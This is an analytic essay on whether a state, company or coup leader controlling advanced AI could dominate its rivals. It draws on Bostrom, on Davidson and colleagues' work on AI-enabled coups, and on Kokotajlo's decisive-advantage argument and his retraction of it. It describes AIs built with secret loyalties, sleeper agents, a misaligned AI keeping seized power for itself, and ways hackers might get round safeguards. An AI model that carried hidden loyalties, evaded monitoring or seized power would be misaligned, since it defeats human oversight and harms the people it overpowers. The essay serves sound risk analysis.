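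Bostrom expects a first strike to become less harmful and less risky as the attacker's technological superiority grows. He imagines a nation that could safely disarm every other nation at the press of a button, without killing anyone and with almost no damage. Its leaders would find a first strike much more tempting. He concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to use that advantage than the United States was in the 1940s.

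Most of these reasons are about what a controller would choose to do, so they don't refute step 4 of the inference, which is only that the controller *could* dominate everyone else. Distrust among conspirators is an exception, because a leader can't carry out his plan if his officers refuse orders or turn on him. It is also the obstacle that AI could most easily remove, because a leader would have nothing to fear from his fifty-nine fellow conspirators if they were obedient machines.

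### What the controller already has

Bostrom lists skills that could help a superintelligence gain power, and several of them are ways to get things that a government already has. The AI might hack into computers to gain processing power, steal money, hijack military robots, or persuade its gatekeepers to let it out of confinement. A government has computers, money and armed forces, and it may be the gatekeeper. Bostrom's takeover scenario also includes a period of covert preparation, whereas a government can fund its AI programme openly through its budget.

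A controller might therefore succeed with an AI that would be too weak to take over by itself if it were misaligned. For example, an AI that was excellent at designing weapons but very bad at deceiving people would have trouble taking over alone, but it could be extremely useful to a defence ministry.

In an online discussion with Kokotajlo, one commenter gave the extreme example of an otherwise mediocre AI that is very good at nuclear strategy. Many companies might be able to build it, but only a country with a large nuclear arsenal could benefit. Even then, he thought the first country to get one probably wouldn't risk a first strike.

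These advantages are greatest inside the controller's own country. US law can force an American company to hand over its chips, but it can't force a Chinese company to. If the controller builds openly, foreign governments also have time to respond. The controller's main weaknesses come from abroad, since a foreign rival can threaten its cities however firmly it rules at home.

### A population without comparable AI

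In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country. They focus on systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt a takeover, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

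Coups normally need many people to go along with them. On the podcast AXRP, Davidson follows the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that soldiers want to avoid fighting one another and so tend to support whichever side they expect to win. A minority can therefore succeed if everyone else thinks it already has. The host, Daniel Filan, found this hard to believe, since a commander with two-thirds of an army ought to beat one with a third. Davidson agreed that the larger side would win if its soldiers all knew they were on the same side, but said that if they were unsure about one another, a tenth of the army might be enough to take over.

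Expectations also protect a government that has the army's support. Davidson says that American military personnel are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would find it very hard to get their help with a coup. He is more worried about executive coups, in which a sitting leader gradually removes the checks on his power, as happened in Venezuela. Even these usually require the help of officials and supporters who have limits on what they will support, and the leader has to give them some plausible justification.

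If AI-controlled machines that obey only the head of state can replace soldiers and civil servants, those people can no longer stop the government by refusing to work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that strikes might also become ineffective, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. A chief executive could also have one generation of AI build a hidden loyalty into the next, and such systems might eventually run a country's armed forces. Researchers have demonstrated "sleeper agents", AIs that conceal their true goals until they can act on them, but hiding loyalties throughout an army would be much harder than demonstrating one.

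Filan suggested that a plot would be harder if the AIs had many different loyalties, as people do. Davidson replied that 10 percent of the AIs could be enough if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The population would then be in much the same position as people in the race ending of *AI 2027*, who have plenty of AI but can't rely on it to defend them.

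People could also be outmatched because they have no comparable AI. If only a president and a few advisers had access to the best system, they would get far better strategic advice than the judges, opposition parties and officers trying to uphold the law. Davidson's condition is that the plotters "can deny access to similarly powerful AI to their opponents". Executive coups often involve a long struggle between a leader and the institutions meant to restrain him, so an advantage in planning and propaganda could matter even without fighting.

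A government has many ways to keep its citizens from getting comparable AI. It can restrict the best models on security grounds, bring the leading companies into a single national project, and seize any data centre that doesn't comply. Without good AI on their side, citizens would be in much the same position as unprepared humanity. Step 3 of the inference, which says that the controller would meet the same opposition as an AI acting alone, could then be nearly true within one country.

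Companies already withhold some models from the public. Anthropic, for example, considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that such a model makes some coups more plausible, mainly because fewer people would have to work together to cause targeted disruption. *The coup that arrived early* (2026) overstates the case by treating Anthropic's announcement of the model as a sign that the danger has already arrived. Limiting access does give a few people capabilities that others lack, but Anthropic limited it for safety, and the announcement is no evidence that anybody is trying to take power.

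### Safeguards and their critics

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend safeguards that would also help against AI takeover. Auditors could check AIs for secret loyalties, developers could be open about what their systems can do, and staff could monitor AIs for suspicious behaviour. Better security could stop insiders from tampering with training. The researchers want these safeguards in place by the time AI can give meaningful help with a coup.

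They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. But they think no one party could remove government oversight or technically enforced terms of service, and that other safeguards would be harder to abolish once people had accepted the case for them. They also hope powerful people will support the safeguards out of self-interest, since none can be sure who would end up in charge.

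One reader of their summary on LessWrong worried that leaders would use the danger of a coup as an excuse to install their own allies at AI companies, and might even race China faster. Another thought hackers could get around the safeguards by impersonating a trusted person or secretly altering the training code. Another suggestion was that companies should never train "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. Someone replied that this was plausible, and that developers could create such models only for particular tests and delete them afterwards.

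Davidson thinks the case for preventing AI-enabled coups is strong because so few people work on this, even if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A reader replied that, on this assumption, a human takeover might be the best available outcome. If an AI takeover would destroy nearly all the value of the future, and a human takeover would destroy 10 percent of it but prevent an AI takeover, the human takeover is better whenever the chance of an AI takeover would otherwise be above 10 percent.

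One answer was that an attempted coup could make an AI takeover easier. The leader has to trust the AI to help seize power, and can't easily have people supervise it because most of them would oppose the plan. If the AI is misaligned, it may keep the power for itself. A coup leader would therefore depend more on the AI's obedience than a lawful government would. After removing everyone who might refuse an order, the leader would also have fewer people who might notice the AI disobeying.

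### Capturing a state or defeating one

The difference between opponents at home and abroad also helps explain a disagreement between Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Kokotajlo argued that an AI project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress was fairly gradual. Christiano doubted that a company could do so, but said "it wouldn't be crazy for a major world power to pull ahead" technologically and eventually be able to win a war easily.

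Part of Christiano's reasoning was that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large fraction of the world's spending, so it would be more like a coalition of states than a company. In Katja Grace's reading group in 2014, he had also argued that if a firm came to dominate the economy, other people would be more likely to confiscate its assets by force than to let it steal the world's resources without serious consequences. Bostrom similarly expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that seems close to superintelligence.

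Kokotajlo replied in a later review of his original post, where he also withdrew part of his argument about how long leads last. He said that he and Christiano might have been talking past each other. He had been imagining a company that took over the American government through lobbying and activism, with the help of advanced technology and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than one at war with the United States. He thinks small entities commonly gain control of large ones.

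Both could be right, since a company that couldn't defeat the American army might still end up commanding it. But capturing the government would not by itself give the company power over China. Like Christiano's major world power, the company would still have to pull ahead of the other powers. Kokotajlo also said he usually imagined the company's own AIs taking over the company first. His example is therefore stronger evidence for AI takeover than for domination by a chief executive, who would have to keep those AIs obedient.

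Grace found it plausible that the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, but thought it would have been hard for any small group within the country to do so. The physicists who knew how to build a bomb didn't command the bombers, and the bomber crews took orders from a government. An AI that could do all their jobs might allow a much smaller group to direct a state's full power.

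A controller could also try to capture a foreign government from within. In a later comment on the 2014 discussion, Kokotajlo pointed to the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men exploited local rebellions to conquer millions of people. A controller could likewise support one faction in a rival country. However, the Spaniards had better technology than the empires they conquered, whereas a rival government with a near-peer AI could use it to look for foreign plots.

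### From power at home to power abroad

Davidson suggests that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. He also thinks a coup could lead to economic dominance. The coup would give its leader personal control of chips, factories and weapons. But the country already had these, so the change of leader wouldn't by itself increase what foreign governments were facing.

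A new ruler might be able to use more of the country's resources. Suppose the government spent 5 percent of national output on AI and weapons before the coup, and the ruler raises this fivefold, to 25 percent. If a rival of the same size stays at 5 percent, the ruler gains a substantial advantage. If the rival also goes to 25 percent, neither gains an advantage over the other, and an authoritarian rival might not need a coup to raise its spending that much.

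The ruler could also force competing AI companies to pool their chips and researchers, or order attacks that an elected government would have rejected. Kokotajlo has pointed out that a state could tax a rapidly growing economy to fund a secret AI project. A company that refused to sell its best technology might run out of money, but the state project's funding would grow with the economy. A government could do this without a coup, although a dictator would face less resistance from taxpayers.

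However, a coup could also make the country weaker. Engineers might leave or sabotage their work, and allies might stop supplying parts. The coup would also show foreign governments how powerful the leader's AI was and that the leader was willing to use it to seize power. Those governments would then have strong reason to spend more on their own AI and weapons.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that whether a coup leader could go on to gain power over other countries would depend on how far ahead in AI the leader's country already was. A successful coup would require very capable AI, so a country with a big lead would probably soon be strong enough to end the international race as well, and its new ruler would already have shown a willingness to use force. "But if the international race is very tight", the commenter added, "that argument doesn't work."

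The researchers illustrate their report with a story about Nathan Reeves, the head of a centralised American AI project that starts in 2030. He makes the project's AIs secretly loyal to him, and the American military starts using them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state. He now rules the United States, but the foreign power still has its army and whatever AI it had before.

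## How a lead is measured, and what faster progress does to it

Whether Reeves could go on to defeat the foreign power depends on how far ahead his AI is. People usually state such leads in months. *AI 2027*, for example, puts DeepCent two months behind OpenBrain. But a two-month lead gives little advantage when AI is improving slowly, and may give a large one when it is improving fast. A figure in months also leaves out things that would matter in a war, such as how many copies of its best AI each side can run.

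### Five kinds of lead

A clock-time lead is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present level. A leader can also be ahead in four other things:

- undisclosed ideas, such as better training methods that the leader has discovered and kept secret
- model quality, meaning how well a single copy of its best AI does a given task
- copies, meaning how many of them its chips can run at once
- deployed systems, meaning the AI already at work in its factories, ministries and armed forces

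One country can lead on some of these measures and trail on others. Suppose Country A's best model is six months ahead of Country B's. Country A also has twice as many chips, but each copy of its model needs four times as much computing power, so it can run only half as many copies. Country A's army is still testing its model, while Country B's army already uses its weaker model in every headquarters. Country A is then ahead in clock time and model quality but behind in copies and deployed systems. Country A might do better at breaking a difficult code, since a million weaker copies could all miss the same trick, but Country B would probably do better at searching thousands of hours of drone footage.

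Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers, among other things, how accelerating growth could enlarge one country's economic lead. In the essay's discussion on LessWrong, Kokotajlo claimed that even Israel might outgrow everyone else. He imagined it six months ahead in an intelligence explosion, with 5 percent of the world's computing power, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He gave up this version of the claim almost at once, because he thought the United States would catch up quickly with so many more chips. Even if Israel had taken six months to make the improvements that put it ahead, a rival that could make them faster would be less than six months behind in clock time.

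Tobias Sytsma, the RAND researcher who wrote *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a formula for combining several kinds of lead. It compares the income per person of two blocs:

Δy = αΔκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

Each Δ is the leader's value minus the follower's, on a logarithmic scale. Here y is income, κ is capital per person, α is capital's share of output, x is the quality of a bloc's technology, and z is its labour per person, counting both people and deployed AI. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities, so two blocs with equal capital have the same income if one has technology half as good but twice as much labour from people and AI together.

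Sytsma tracks hardware separately, because a shortage of chips can hold back deployment however good the technology is. In the model, one kind of lead can also produce another. A bloc that uses AI widely gains data and experience, which it can use to improve the technology, and its extra income can pay for more chips. The model is about income and assumes that AI can perfectly replace human workers, so it can't be used to predict who would win a war.

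The two largest AI powers may well differ in this way. The Modern War Institute at West Point counts more than 4,000 data centres in the United States and about 400 in China, although this doesn't show how many chips they contain. But Sytsma argues in *Decisive Economic Advantage* that China is good at deploying technology and building infrastructure on a large scale, which could give it an advantage even without the best models.

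Secrecy makes a lead harder to judge from outside. Companies use new models internally for months before they release them. *AI-enabled coups* notes that Anthropic developed one version of its Claude model between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Anyone comparing public products that May would have missed it. A country could also look further behind than it is if it keeps its best model for its own use.

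### Turning months into a ratio

Suppose the follower is always as capable as the leader was L months earlier. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then the factor by which the leader has improved in the last L months.

If capability doubles every D months, the leader goes through L/D doublings in that time:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays the same as long as the pace of progress does. For a six-month lead, it is about 1.4 when capability doubles once a year, 2.8 when it doubles every four months and 64 when it doubles every month. If the world moved from yearly to monthly doublings, a small advantage would become a very large one, even though the follower would still be only six months behind. The ratio would reach 64 only after the leader had spent six months at the faster pace.

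Progress might also keep accelerating. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Let the leader's capability at time t be K/(T − t), where K is a constant and T is the moment at which the curve shoots up to infinity. The follower's capability is K/(T − t + L), so

ratio = (T − t + L)/(T − t) = 1 + L/(T − t)

where T − t is the time left before the leader's curve diverges. A six-month lead gives a ratio of 1.5 with twelve months left, 3 with three months left and 7 with one month left. A week or so before the end it would be about 25. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula has to fail at some point before T. But it shows how a lead that stays constant in months can keep growing as a ratio.

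A month before the end, hyperbolic growth gives a ratio of only 7, while steady monthly doubling gives 64, because the hyperbolic leader spent most of the previous six months improving more slowly than one doubling a month. The ratio depends on how much progress the leader has made over the whole length of its lead, and a very high speed in the last few weeks may not add up to much.

If progress levels off, a follower L months behind catches up L months after the leader stops improving, when it reaches the same ceiling. Suppose capability has been doubling every month and the leader, six months ahead, suddenly stops improving. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's falls from 64 to 8 after three months and to 1 after six. A leader that wanted to use its 64-fold advantage after reaching the ceiling would have to do so while the advantage was shrinking.

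| Path that both sides follow, six months apart | Moment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | Any | 1.4 |
| Doubling every 4 months | Any | 2.8 |
| Doubling every month | Any | 64 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 12 months left | 1.5 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 3 months left | 3 |
| Hyperbolic growth | 1 month left | 7 |
| Doubling every month, then no progress | 3 months after the leader stops | 8 |
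| Doubling every month, then no progress | 6 months after the leader stops | 1 |

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives some idea of which rows might be realistic. It uses effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. The effective compute used to train the best models had recently been doubling about every three months, so a six-month lead would have meant a ratio of about 4. According to the essay, progress could conceivably become a hundred times faster eventually, with a doubling every day or so.

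No leader could keep doubling its effective compute every day for six months. Forethought estimates, with large uncertainty, that better software could raise effective compute roughly a trillionfold, or about forty doublings, before it approached physical limits. At one doubling a day, the leader would get there in about forty days. A rival six months behind would face an enormous gap for most of those six months, and would then close it if it could make the same forty days of progress.

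The essay also describes a "bumpy" scenario, in which software improves rapidly but slows down after about three orders of magnitude. The burst alone could put the leader up to a thousand times ahead. Once the rival had gone through its own burst, the ratio between them would fall back to whatever the slower pace implied. In a "rapid" scenario, the burst is at least a thousand times larger and improvements in chips follow before progress slows noticeably, so the rival would have no pause in which to catch up.

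Davidson's own estimates are less extreme than a doubling a day. According to *AI-enabled coups*, he thinks there is a 40 percent chance that in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. Progress would then average nine times its recent speed, and a four-month lead would be like the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a much cruder language model that OpenAI released about three years earlier.

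These formulas look more exact than they are, because "capability" is a stylised quantity and the ratio depends on how we measure it. If we measured the square of capability instead, a ratio of 7 would become 49 and a ratio of 64 would become 4,096, though neither country's AI had changed. Davidson and Kokotajlo's discussion of a six-month lead in an intelligence explosion like the one in *AI 2027* shows how much the choice of measure matters. Davidson put the lead at about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, which implies a doubling roughly every nine days. He thought this might be like having a thousand times more researchers, who think four times faster and are much smarter. Kokotajlo estimated that the leader's AI would speed up research about a hundred times as much as the follower's, and he compared the lead to being fifty years ahead in military technology.

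So the same six-month lead might be a ratio of a million or a hundred, depending on the measure. Neither number shows how many battles the leader would win. We can compare the lead with R, the ratio the leader needs to overpower its rival, only if both are measured on the same scale, and nobody has found R on any of these scales. Kokotajlo's comparison with fifty years of military technology, from an argument he first made in 2019, at least relates the lead to something armies have experienced.

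### Thirty years ahead

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, was replying to people who thought that gradual progress would keep rivals nearly equal. He accepted a forecast by Paul Christiano that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", with no sudden jump by one project. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI, or a single project, would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His argument went like this:

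1. Since the Industrial Revolution began, a state thirty years ahead of the rest of the world could have conquered it.
2. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years will represent as much progress as thirty years did, so it should be enough.
3. The leading AI project could build up a lead of that length by keeping its discoveries secret.
4. So one project might gain a decisive strategic advantage even if progress is gradual.

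To make the historical premise clearer, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player with 400 more points than an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland and about 400 above the entire world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have taken over the world of 30 years earlier.

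His evidence was mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete in turn. He thought that aircraft fighting others built thirty years earlier would be limited only by how much ammunition they could carry. He also thought any great power of 1910 could have conquered Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

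He had to use imaginary contests because, as that last example shows, no great power ever got thirty years ahead of all the others. This was because several nations always stayed near the front and kept one another in check. The colonial conquests show what a technological lead can do to people who are far behind, but a controller's most dangerous rivals would be more like the other great powers.

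One reader objected to the thought experiment of moving the Germany of 1939 to 1910. He said Germany relied on international trade that didn't exist in 1910, and tsarist Russia could not have supplied the goods that the Soviet Union supplied until 1941. Kokotajlo replied that the Germans could conquer western Europe before their economy collapsed, and then use the industry there. The reader expected territory to fall as fast as German tanks reached it, but he didn't think Germany had enough fuel and munitions in reserve to finish the conquest, or that the industry of 1910 could make enough fuel and steel of the right quality. Kokotajlo, who described himself as an armchair general, admitted that the reader might be right.

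The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, where most of the serious weapons the Americans faced when they invaded had come from a war that ended in 1989. He considered this close to a thirty-year gap, and the United States still suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan but wasn't sure what it implied for AI. I think it weakens his premise less than the fuel shortage does, because the Afghan example is about governing a country after defeating its army, whereas the tanks might not even have reached the enemy's capital.

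Another reader pointed out that the figure of thirty years came from large countries, which already had a sizeable share of the world's resources. An AI project that spent a billion dollars a year had about a hundred-thousandth of those resources, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match the world. Kokotajlo didn't think income was a good measure of how close anyone was to taking over, but he agreed that the number of years should depend on size. He thought the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970.

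A company's lead may also be narrower than a country's. A third reader noted that an aircraft maker sent back thirty years would lack the materials and parts it buys from other firms. An AI project might similarly have software decades ahead of its time but only ordinary chips to run it on. This reader thought Kokotajlo's argument still held, partly because AI has more uses than most technologies.

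### How a project might get ahead

Kokotajlo's critics said that one project could pull ahead only if it innovated faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a toy model in which several projects discover ideas and choose whether to publish or hoard each one. Each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most ideas to work with, so it discovers new ones slightly faster than any other single project, and its hoard grows faster too. Its lead over the second-best project widens even though the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

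Ideas can still escape through leaks, spies and products that competitors take apart. Kokotajlo expected these to speed up much less than research, because people would still do the leaking and spying. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought one AI project would be much easier to keep secret than an entire economy. He also expected investors or a parent company to support a project through about five years without sales, as Google's parent company supported DeepMind.

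Christiano objected that the model leaves out trade. Companies sell access to their private technology, which pays for more research, and buy access to other companies' technology. A project that refused to sell would have less money and would fall behind. Kokotajlo thought this was true in the long run but that the project might need only a few years.

He imagined a leading project whose one-year lead shrinks to six months. He wrote that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But six months multiplied by 10 to 100 is 5 to 50 years. Unless progress had become faster than Christiano forecast, only the upper part of that range would reach his thirty-year standard.

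The claim about leaks came up again in Kokotajlo's later discussion with Davidson. Kokotajlo said that if China's technology advanced a hundred times faster than normal, American engineers would still need about as long as ever to take apart a Chinese product and copy it. Davidson asked why AI should speed up designing a product more than copying it. Kokotajlo then realised that they had been picturing different opponents. He had imagined superintelligence on one side and humans on the other. He agreed that if Germany, France and Brazil had similarly capable AI, copying might speed up almost a hundredfold too.

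His argument that copying would be slow, like the argument that AI could take over, therefore works best against rivals without comparable AI. He still thought that in a fast intelligence explosion, a rival six months behind would copy too slowly, and that its copies would probably be obsolete by the time it finished.

### The retraction

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew the 2019 argument. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In his example, one project has 100 hoarded ideas and another has 10, so the leader is 90 ideas ahead. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone starts discovering ideas ten times as fast, the follower gains 300 a year, and the 90-idea gap is less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need to be 900 ideas ahead.

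He compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate one after the other on the way to a motorway. If they are three seconds apart at 10 metres per second, the distance between them is 30 metres. When both have reached 30 metres per second, they are 90 metres apart but still separated by three seconds. Similarly, if every project hoards all its ideas, the leader gets further ahead in ideas while its lead in time stays the same.

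He thought it more realistic that the leading project would discover perhaps 10 percent of its new ideas itself and get the other 90 percent from public research. In the car comparison, a strong wind now pushes both cars equally and provides 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration. If the wind provided all of the acceleration, the cars would still be 30 metres apart when they reached 30 metres per second, but the time gap would have shrunk from three seconds to one. With the wind providing 90 percent, the distance grows a little and the time gap still shrinks a lot.

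His historical premise makes the mistake easier to see. If a thirty-year lead was sufficient when a follower gained 30 ideas a year, the leader needed an advantage of 900 ideas. A follower gaining 300 ideas a year would make up that advantage in three years, so a three-year lead would be enough. But a leader that starts with an advantage of 90 ideas would still have to extend it by 810.

| Situation | Lead in ideas | Clock-time lead | Enough, if 900 ideas are needed? |
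|---|---|---|---|
| Before progress speeds up | 90 | 3 years | No |
| Ten times faster, all new ideas secret | 900 | 3 years | Yes |
| Ten times faster, most new ideas public, hoard doubles | 180 | About 7 months | No |
| Ten times faster, all new ideas public | 90 | About 4 months | No |

Kokotajlo concluded that if the leading project produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to thirty years would have been in the twentieth century.

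The formulas for the capability ratio assume that the follower has to repeat everything the leader did, so they describe the case in which all new ideas stay secret. Public research makes the ratio smaller. Suppose the two projects in his example can also draw on 1,000 public ideas. The leader then has 1,100 ideas and the follower 1,010, so the leader has about 9 percent more. If the number of public ideas grows to 10,000 while each project's secret ideas double, the leader has 10,200 and the follower 10,020, a difference of less than 2 percent.

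He still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough if progress were 10 to 100 times faster, and that technological leads of this length are fairly common. But he gave up the claim that there was a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years while everything sped up. In the comments on the review, he said that his core argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion, because a strong automatic force makes a decisive advantage unlikely when many projects share in the progress.

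That force weakens if one project does a large share of the research. Kokotajlo thought one corporation with 30 percent of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive advantage. His later claim that six months could be worth fifty years is consistent with this, because he was imagining an intelligence explosion in which one project's own AIs do most of its research and few humans know its secrets. So it matters a great deal whether AI progress speeds up inside one project or across the whole field.

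One commenter suggested that secrecy might also get easier. If research speeds up a great deal while spying and gossip stay at human speed, a project can accumulate more secrets before any of them leak. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but he didn't know whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinking of the lead. He predicted only that a decisive advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

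### Which lead matters for domination

Another commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe". He called his model "a bit janky" because it measured the lead in clock time and then assumed that the lead needed would shrink as progress sped up. He thought a model based on ideas would probably be better. He hoped someone could find data showing that the lead needed for domination had shortened as the world produced more ideas per year, but nobody in the discussion had any.

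If a leader's advantage depends on how many ideas it is ahead by, a general speed-up doesn't affect it as long as the lead stays at 90 ideas. But the same speed-up harms the leader if the advantage depends on time, because it now has four months instead of three years to build weapons and train people to use them. Which measure matters may depend on the task. A leader might need only a few secret ideas to break into a computer network in an afternoon, but it would need time to build a fleet of drones.

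Counting ideas also treats them all as equal. The commenter who raised this problem distinguished a "broad" advantage, spread over many capabilities, from a "tall" one, which is overwhelming in a single important capability. He expected progress in each field to come in bursts, as researchers make the easy discoveries and then slow down, so different countries might each be far ahead in different fields. Kokotajlo replied that if taking over the world requires many capabilities, these bursts might average out and leave the rivals about equal. They would not average out if one capability were enough.

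Another suggestion was to use economic power as an upper bound on what a takeover requires. On this view, an AI with the equivalent of more than half of the world's output could probably take over by military force alone, and any cleverer method would require less. But half of the world's output might be too little against a rival with nuclear missiles. Kokotajlo preferred to list the skills that might let someone take over, and then look for a way to measure each.

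## How large a lead must be to overpower armed states

A government whose AI is slightly worse than the leader's might protect itself by copying what the leader does. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) develops a version of this idea for a contest between people and misaligned AIs. The name comes from a proof that the second player can't have a strategy that always wins in symmetrical board games where an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible.

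Christiano assumes that whatever strategy a misaligned AI uses to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans can use an analogous one to "capture a similar amount of flexible influence". Flexible influence means things useful for almost any goal, such as money, computers and knowledge. Suppose misaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources, and humans with equally good, obedient AI control the other 99 percent. The humans could split into 99 groups, each with as much as the misaligned AIs. If every group copies the misaligned AIs' strategy, each should expect to end up with about as much influence as those AIs, so humans should keep about 99 percent of the total.

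By the same reasoning, if two rival governments have equally good AIs and one starts with 60 percent of their combined resources, it should end up with about 60 percent on average. A 60 percent chance of winning everything gives the same average as a certainty of keeping 60 percent, so the assumption doesn't rule out domination. But it does suggest that a leader whose only advantage is size can't count on dominating.

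Christiano gives several exceptions. If people can't make advanced AI obedient, misaligned AIs will benefit from its full abilities and humans won't. People are also easier to kill than software, so they couldn't match some of the threats a misaligned AI could make. People may care less than the AI about the distant future, so they may spend resources that it would invest. In the discussion under the post, Christiano added that some people might give their resources to a misaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

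Wei Dai, a commenter, doubted that people could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. He thought an AI that respected its user's mistakes would do much worse than one that didn't. Christiano replied that the user could give very broad instructions, such as an order to acquire flexible influence that the user could later use for anything, and leave the details to the AI.

Most of these exceptions depend on differences between people and AIs, so they matter less when two governments both have obedient AIs. Both governments have citizens who can die and leaders who make mistakes. However, copying still fails if the rival's AI isn't good enough to carry out the leader's strategy. A participant in Katja Grace's reading group mentioned a similar chess contest. The grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, working with an older program rated about 3050, played the best program of the time, rated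 3290, and lost 3.5 to 0.5. A gap of 240 Elo points predicts a score of about 80 percent for the stronger side, or 3.2 points out of 4, so there is no sign that Naroditsky's help made up for the older program's weakness. Four games are very few, though, and a government resisting domination only has to avoid losing.

Copying also fails if a strategy works only for whoever uses it first. An extra move never hurts a player in the board games, but it can decide a war. Two governments might have the same plan for disabling each other's air bases and networks in one afternoon, and whichever acted second might have already lost the forces it needed to carry out the plan.

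### Attack, defence and numbers

Whether a modest lead is enough depends heavily on the relative cost of attack and defence. If a dollar of attack costs ten dollars to stop, a leader with a slightly better AI and a similar budget could do terrible damage, but so could its rival, and whoever attacked first might win. If a dollar of attack costs only ten cents to stop, the leader needs about ten times its rival's budget to break through, or an AI good enough to make up the difference.

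A small advantage can also grow during the fighting, because each unit that one side loses is a unit that can no longer shoot back. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester described this process during the First World War. Let A and B be the number of units on each side, and let a and b be their quality, meaning how many enemy units each one knocks out per hour:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Under Lanchester's square law, aA² − bB² stays constant during the fighting, where A and B are the numbers of units on each side and a and b are the quality of each unit. If both sides fight to the end, the side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers wins. A side with three times as many units has three times as many shooting and spreads the enemy's fire over three times as many targets, so its opponent needs nine times the quality per unit to match it.

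Suppose two sides have 100 units each and the leader's are 1.4 times as good, which is the ratio a six-month lead gives when capability doubles once a year. When the rival has lost all its units, the leader still has 53. But if the rival starts with 200 units, the leader needs four times the quality to match it. That would take an eight-month lead when capability doubles every four months, and a longer one if fighting quality improves less than AI capability does.

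Lanchester's law is a useful illustration, but the evidence that it fits real battles is weak. J. H. Engel found in 1954 that it fitted the American losses on Iwo Jima well. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) used daily data from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and found that neither the square law nor its simplest alternatives fitted particularly well. One alternative, the linear law, describes fights in which units meet one at a time. Under that law, a side facing three times its numbers needs only three times the quality. Both laws also leave out terrain, surprise and surrender, although real armies usually stop fighting long before they have lost everyone.

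Winning the battles may not be enough either, as the United States found in Afghanistan. Mateusz also cites the American wars in Vietnam and Iraq, and North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have stone-age technology and have violently rejected attempts at contact.

North Sentinel is poor evidence because no modern state has tried very hard to conquer it. As Mateusz notes, industrialised countries have little to gain from making contact. Iraq is better evidence, because American-led forces took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003 and then spent years failing to control the country. But a controller that only wanted to stop a rival from building better AI might not need to govern the rival's territory.

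### Cortés, Kuwait and the atomic bomb

People who think a technological lead can be decisive often cite historical examples. In the 2014 reading group, one participant gave the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires as examples of decisive strategic advantage. He thought the conquests weren't a fluke, because small forces with better technology had succeeded twice.

Others in the group thought hostages, disease and local allies explained much of the outcome. The course of the Aztec war supports them. In June 1520 the Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed several hundred of his men, despite the Spaniards' horses, steel and guns. Smallpox then spread through the city and killed its new ruler. When Cortés besieged it the following year, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other states opposed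 to the Aztecs.

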